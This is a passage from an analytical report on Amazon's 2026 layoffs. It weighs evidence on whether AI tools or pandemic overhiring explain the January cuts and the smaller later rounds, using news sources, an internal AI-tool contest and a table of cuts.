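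The twelve people who spoke to CNBC are a tiny sample, and contented employees have less reason to talk to a reporter. Workloads also tend to rise for a while after any layoff, because even people whose jobs were mostly unnecessary did a few tasks that someone else now has to learn. It would be more telling if people were still overloaded a year later. The CNBC report came out less than six months after the January announcement, and less than three months after most affected US staff would have finished their notice periods.

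Quality may also have slipped, since Amazon's retail website had a run of serious failures within weeks of the January announcement. But one bad week doesn't establish a trend, and the cloud business grew faster in each of the next two quarters, which suggests that the cuts didn't drive away cloud customers.

### Galetti's contest and the hours it saved

By spring, employees' opinions of Amazon's AI tools were mixed. Shopifreaks quotes software engineer Andrew Z. Chen, who could no longer imagine a workday without them. A former product manager in Los Angeles thought people were adopting AI more from "fear of irrelevance" than from excitement.

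The most detailed account of AI saving labour is a 25 August post on Amazon's news site, in which Galetti described how she wrote her 100,000 lines of code. Her output is slightly less surprising given that she started her career as a software developer and was returning to it after 25 years, according to PPC Land. On a flight back to Seattle, she used Kiro to build a working application that collected entries for an internal contest, which asked employees in her department, with or without a technical background, to build something useful with AI.

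At least 1,500 people took part, perhaps one in seven of her department. One of them automated a manual check, cutting the time it takes from nearly four hours to a second. Amazon says this saves tens of thousands of hours a year.

That is a large saving for one tool, but it is small next to the layoffs. If a full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, 20,000 to 50,000 hours is the work of 10 to 25 people. Amazon would need about 60 to 150 tools that each saved as much to do the work of the roughly 1,500 human resources jobs it was reportedly preparing to cut in October 2025. The contest may have produced many smaller savings, but PPC Land points out that the post doesn't show how many of the tools stayed in use or how much engineering support they needed.

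Galetti did not mention the layoffs in her post. According to PPC Land, Amazon presents the tools as a way to let non-technical staff get software built without waiting for engineers and to free the engineers for other work.

Amazon's engineering leaders still wanted engineers to adopt AI in the autumn. In the memo criticising usage measures, they also told engineers that those who didn't learn the technology risked being left behind, according to Free Press Journal's *How Many Employees Has Amazon Laid Off This Year?* (2026).

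### Six smaller rounds

Amazon kept cutting jobs after January, but in much smaller numbers. The American Bazaar's *Got laid off today* (2026) reports cuts in March and May.

| Date in 2026 | Where | Jobs cut | Amazon's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Robotics | A small round | Not reported |
| May | Services for outside sellers | "Relatively small" | A regular review of its organisation |
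| July | The unit that builds its own AI models | Not disclosed | Sharper focus on what matters most to customers |
| Early October | Retail, including customer service and engineering | Hundreds, or about 1,000 | Not reported |
| 28 October | Devices, mainly software development | About 250 | Efficiency and its product plans |
| 1 December | Kindle, books, Amazon Business and human resources | A few hundred, or fewer than 1,000 | A structure better suited to its priorities |

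The sizes of two of the cuts are uncertain because news outlets disagree. For early October, Bishop's *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit* (2026) gives the lower figure, and Quasim's *Amazon cuts 250 jobs in devices unit* (2026) gives the higher one. For December, EconoTimes' *Amazon Confirms Corporate Job Cuts During AWS re:Invent* (2026) reports both GeekWire's estimate of a few hundred and Reuters' upper limit.

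In late October, Free Press Journal put Amazon's 2026 job cuts at about 17,250. That is the sum of the January round and the two October rounds, so it omits an earlier round of fewer than 1,000 that the same article lists. The October rounds total about 1,250, and counting the omitted round and December's as 1,000 each brings the disclosed cuts since January to at most about 3,250. This excludes the July cuts and perhaps some others, so the later rounds probably amount to a few thousand jobs, or around a tenth of the 30,000.

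Galetti's January statement has held up on a close reading. She wrote that "broad reductions every few months" were not the plan, and none of the later rounds was broad. She also wrote in the memo that every team would keep making "adjustments as appropriate", which fairly describes what followed. Amazon had made similar cuts before January. The Spokesman-Review mentions 84 people in Seattle and Bellevue who lost their jobs in December 2025, separately from the October round. Still, employees who took her statement to mean that the layoffs were over had reason to be disappointed, because Amazon made a new cut every couple of months.

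Amazon, however, told the Seattle outlet MyNorthwest that the December cuts were part of those it had already announced, according to *Amazon Layoffs Hit Hundreds as Company Says AI Isn't to Blame* (Grace L., 2026). If so, the plan behind the 30,000 job cuts was still unfinished ten months later, and the December cuts are little evidence of a new decision. But Amazon said in January that it didn't plan repeated broad cuts, so it has an obvious interest in not calling this a new round.

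### Whether AI explains the later rounds

Grace L. also wrote that Amazon insisted AI had nothing to do with the December layoffs, but she quotes no such denial. Brad Glasser, the spokesperson she quotes, talked about team structures and did not mention AI. EconoTimes said only that Amazon had not named AI as a direct cause. A flat denial would go further than January's, which covered only the "vast majority" of cuts. But her article probably restates the company's usual explanation of bureaucracy and pandemic hiring, so it would be a mistake to treat it as evidence of a new, stronger claim.

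AI seems more likely to have replaced workers in some of the later cuts than in January's, because the later ones fell on customer service and software development. In December, Amazon cut jobs in human resources, where Galetti's contest had produced new tools a few months earlier.

Each case has ordinary explanations. The devices unit had just launched new Kindles, tablets and an alarm clock, and a team needs fewer developers once its products are finished. Amazon had already targeted human resources in October 2025, well before the contest, so it didn't need the new tools as a reason to cut the department again. Amazon has not said how much of the customer service work AI now handles.

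The July cuts are the hardest to explain if Amazon was shedding other staff to pay for AI, because they fell on people who built AI. Their unit is named after artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can learn and apply knowledge as broadly as a person. *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report* (Millward, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that large AI models were still among the most important things Amazon was working on. Amazon may have just dropped some projects. It could also have decided to rely more on other companies' models, which its cloud business sells in growing numbers, and to spend the money on data centres. In that case, Amazon would have cut one kind of AI work to fund another.

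Overall, though, the later rounds don't follow capital spending as that explanation predicts. Amazon raised its 2026 spending plan by a tenth in July, but its layoffs stayed small. This is weaker evidence against the explanation than it looks, because Jassy blamed the increase mainly on more expensive memory chips, and a company might treat a jump in prices as temporary. It is also weak evidence against the version in which Amazon cut jobs to protect its profits, because its operating margin reached a record in the third quarter, and by then it had less reason to save on salaries. Grace L. notes that Microsoft has openly given rising AI investment as one reason for its cuts, while Amazon has resisted that explanation.

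The shrinking layoff rounds fit overhiring best. A company with too many people should make one large correction and then return to minor trimming, which is more or less what happened. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder and executive chairman, also said in a Fox News interview that the company overhired during the pandemic, according to Free Press Journal. But a company that cut too early in the hope of AI savings would also pause, as would one that had planned a single reorganisation for any other reason.

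### Better AI and fewer layoffs

AI improved a great deal while Amazon's layoffs were shrinking. At the rate METR estimated, the length of the software tasks AI could complete grew nearly sixfold between late January and late October 2026. Yet Amazon cut a few thousand jobs at most in the two October rounds and the December one. If AI had been good enough to replace many thousands of Amazon's staff in January, one would expect it to have replaced far more by the autumn.

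This is a fairly good argument against replacement as the main cause of the January cuts, but it is incomplete because a growing company can replace labour without laying anyone off. Amazon's sales grew by 16% over a period when it may have added few or no office workers. If its corporate workforce did stay flat, AI could have been doing a great deal of work that new employees would once have done. Only a current headcount, ideally broken down by occupation, could show this.

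It would still be weak evidence of why Amazon cut jobs in January. The months in between are more useful, because if AI had replaced the workers, nobody would have had to cover for them. Reports from those months mostly describe colleagues taking on more work, so AI was not ready to do at least some of the jobs when people left. Amazon's records of who took over each team's tasks that spring would show how common this was.
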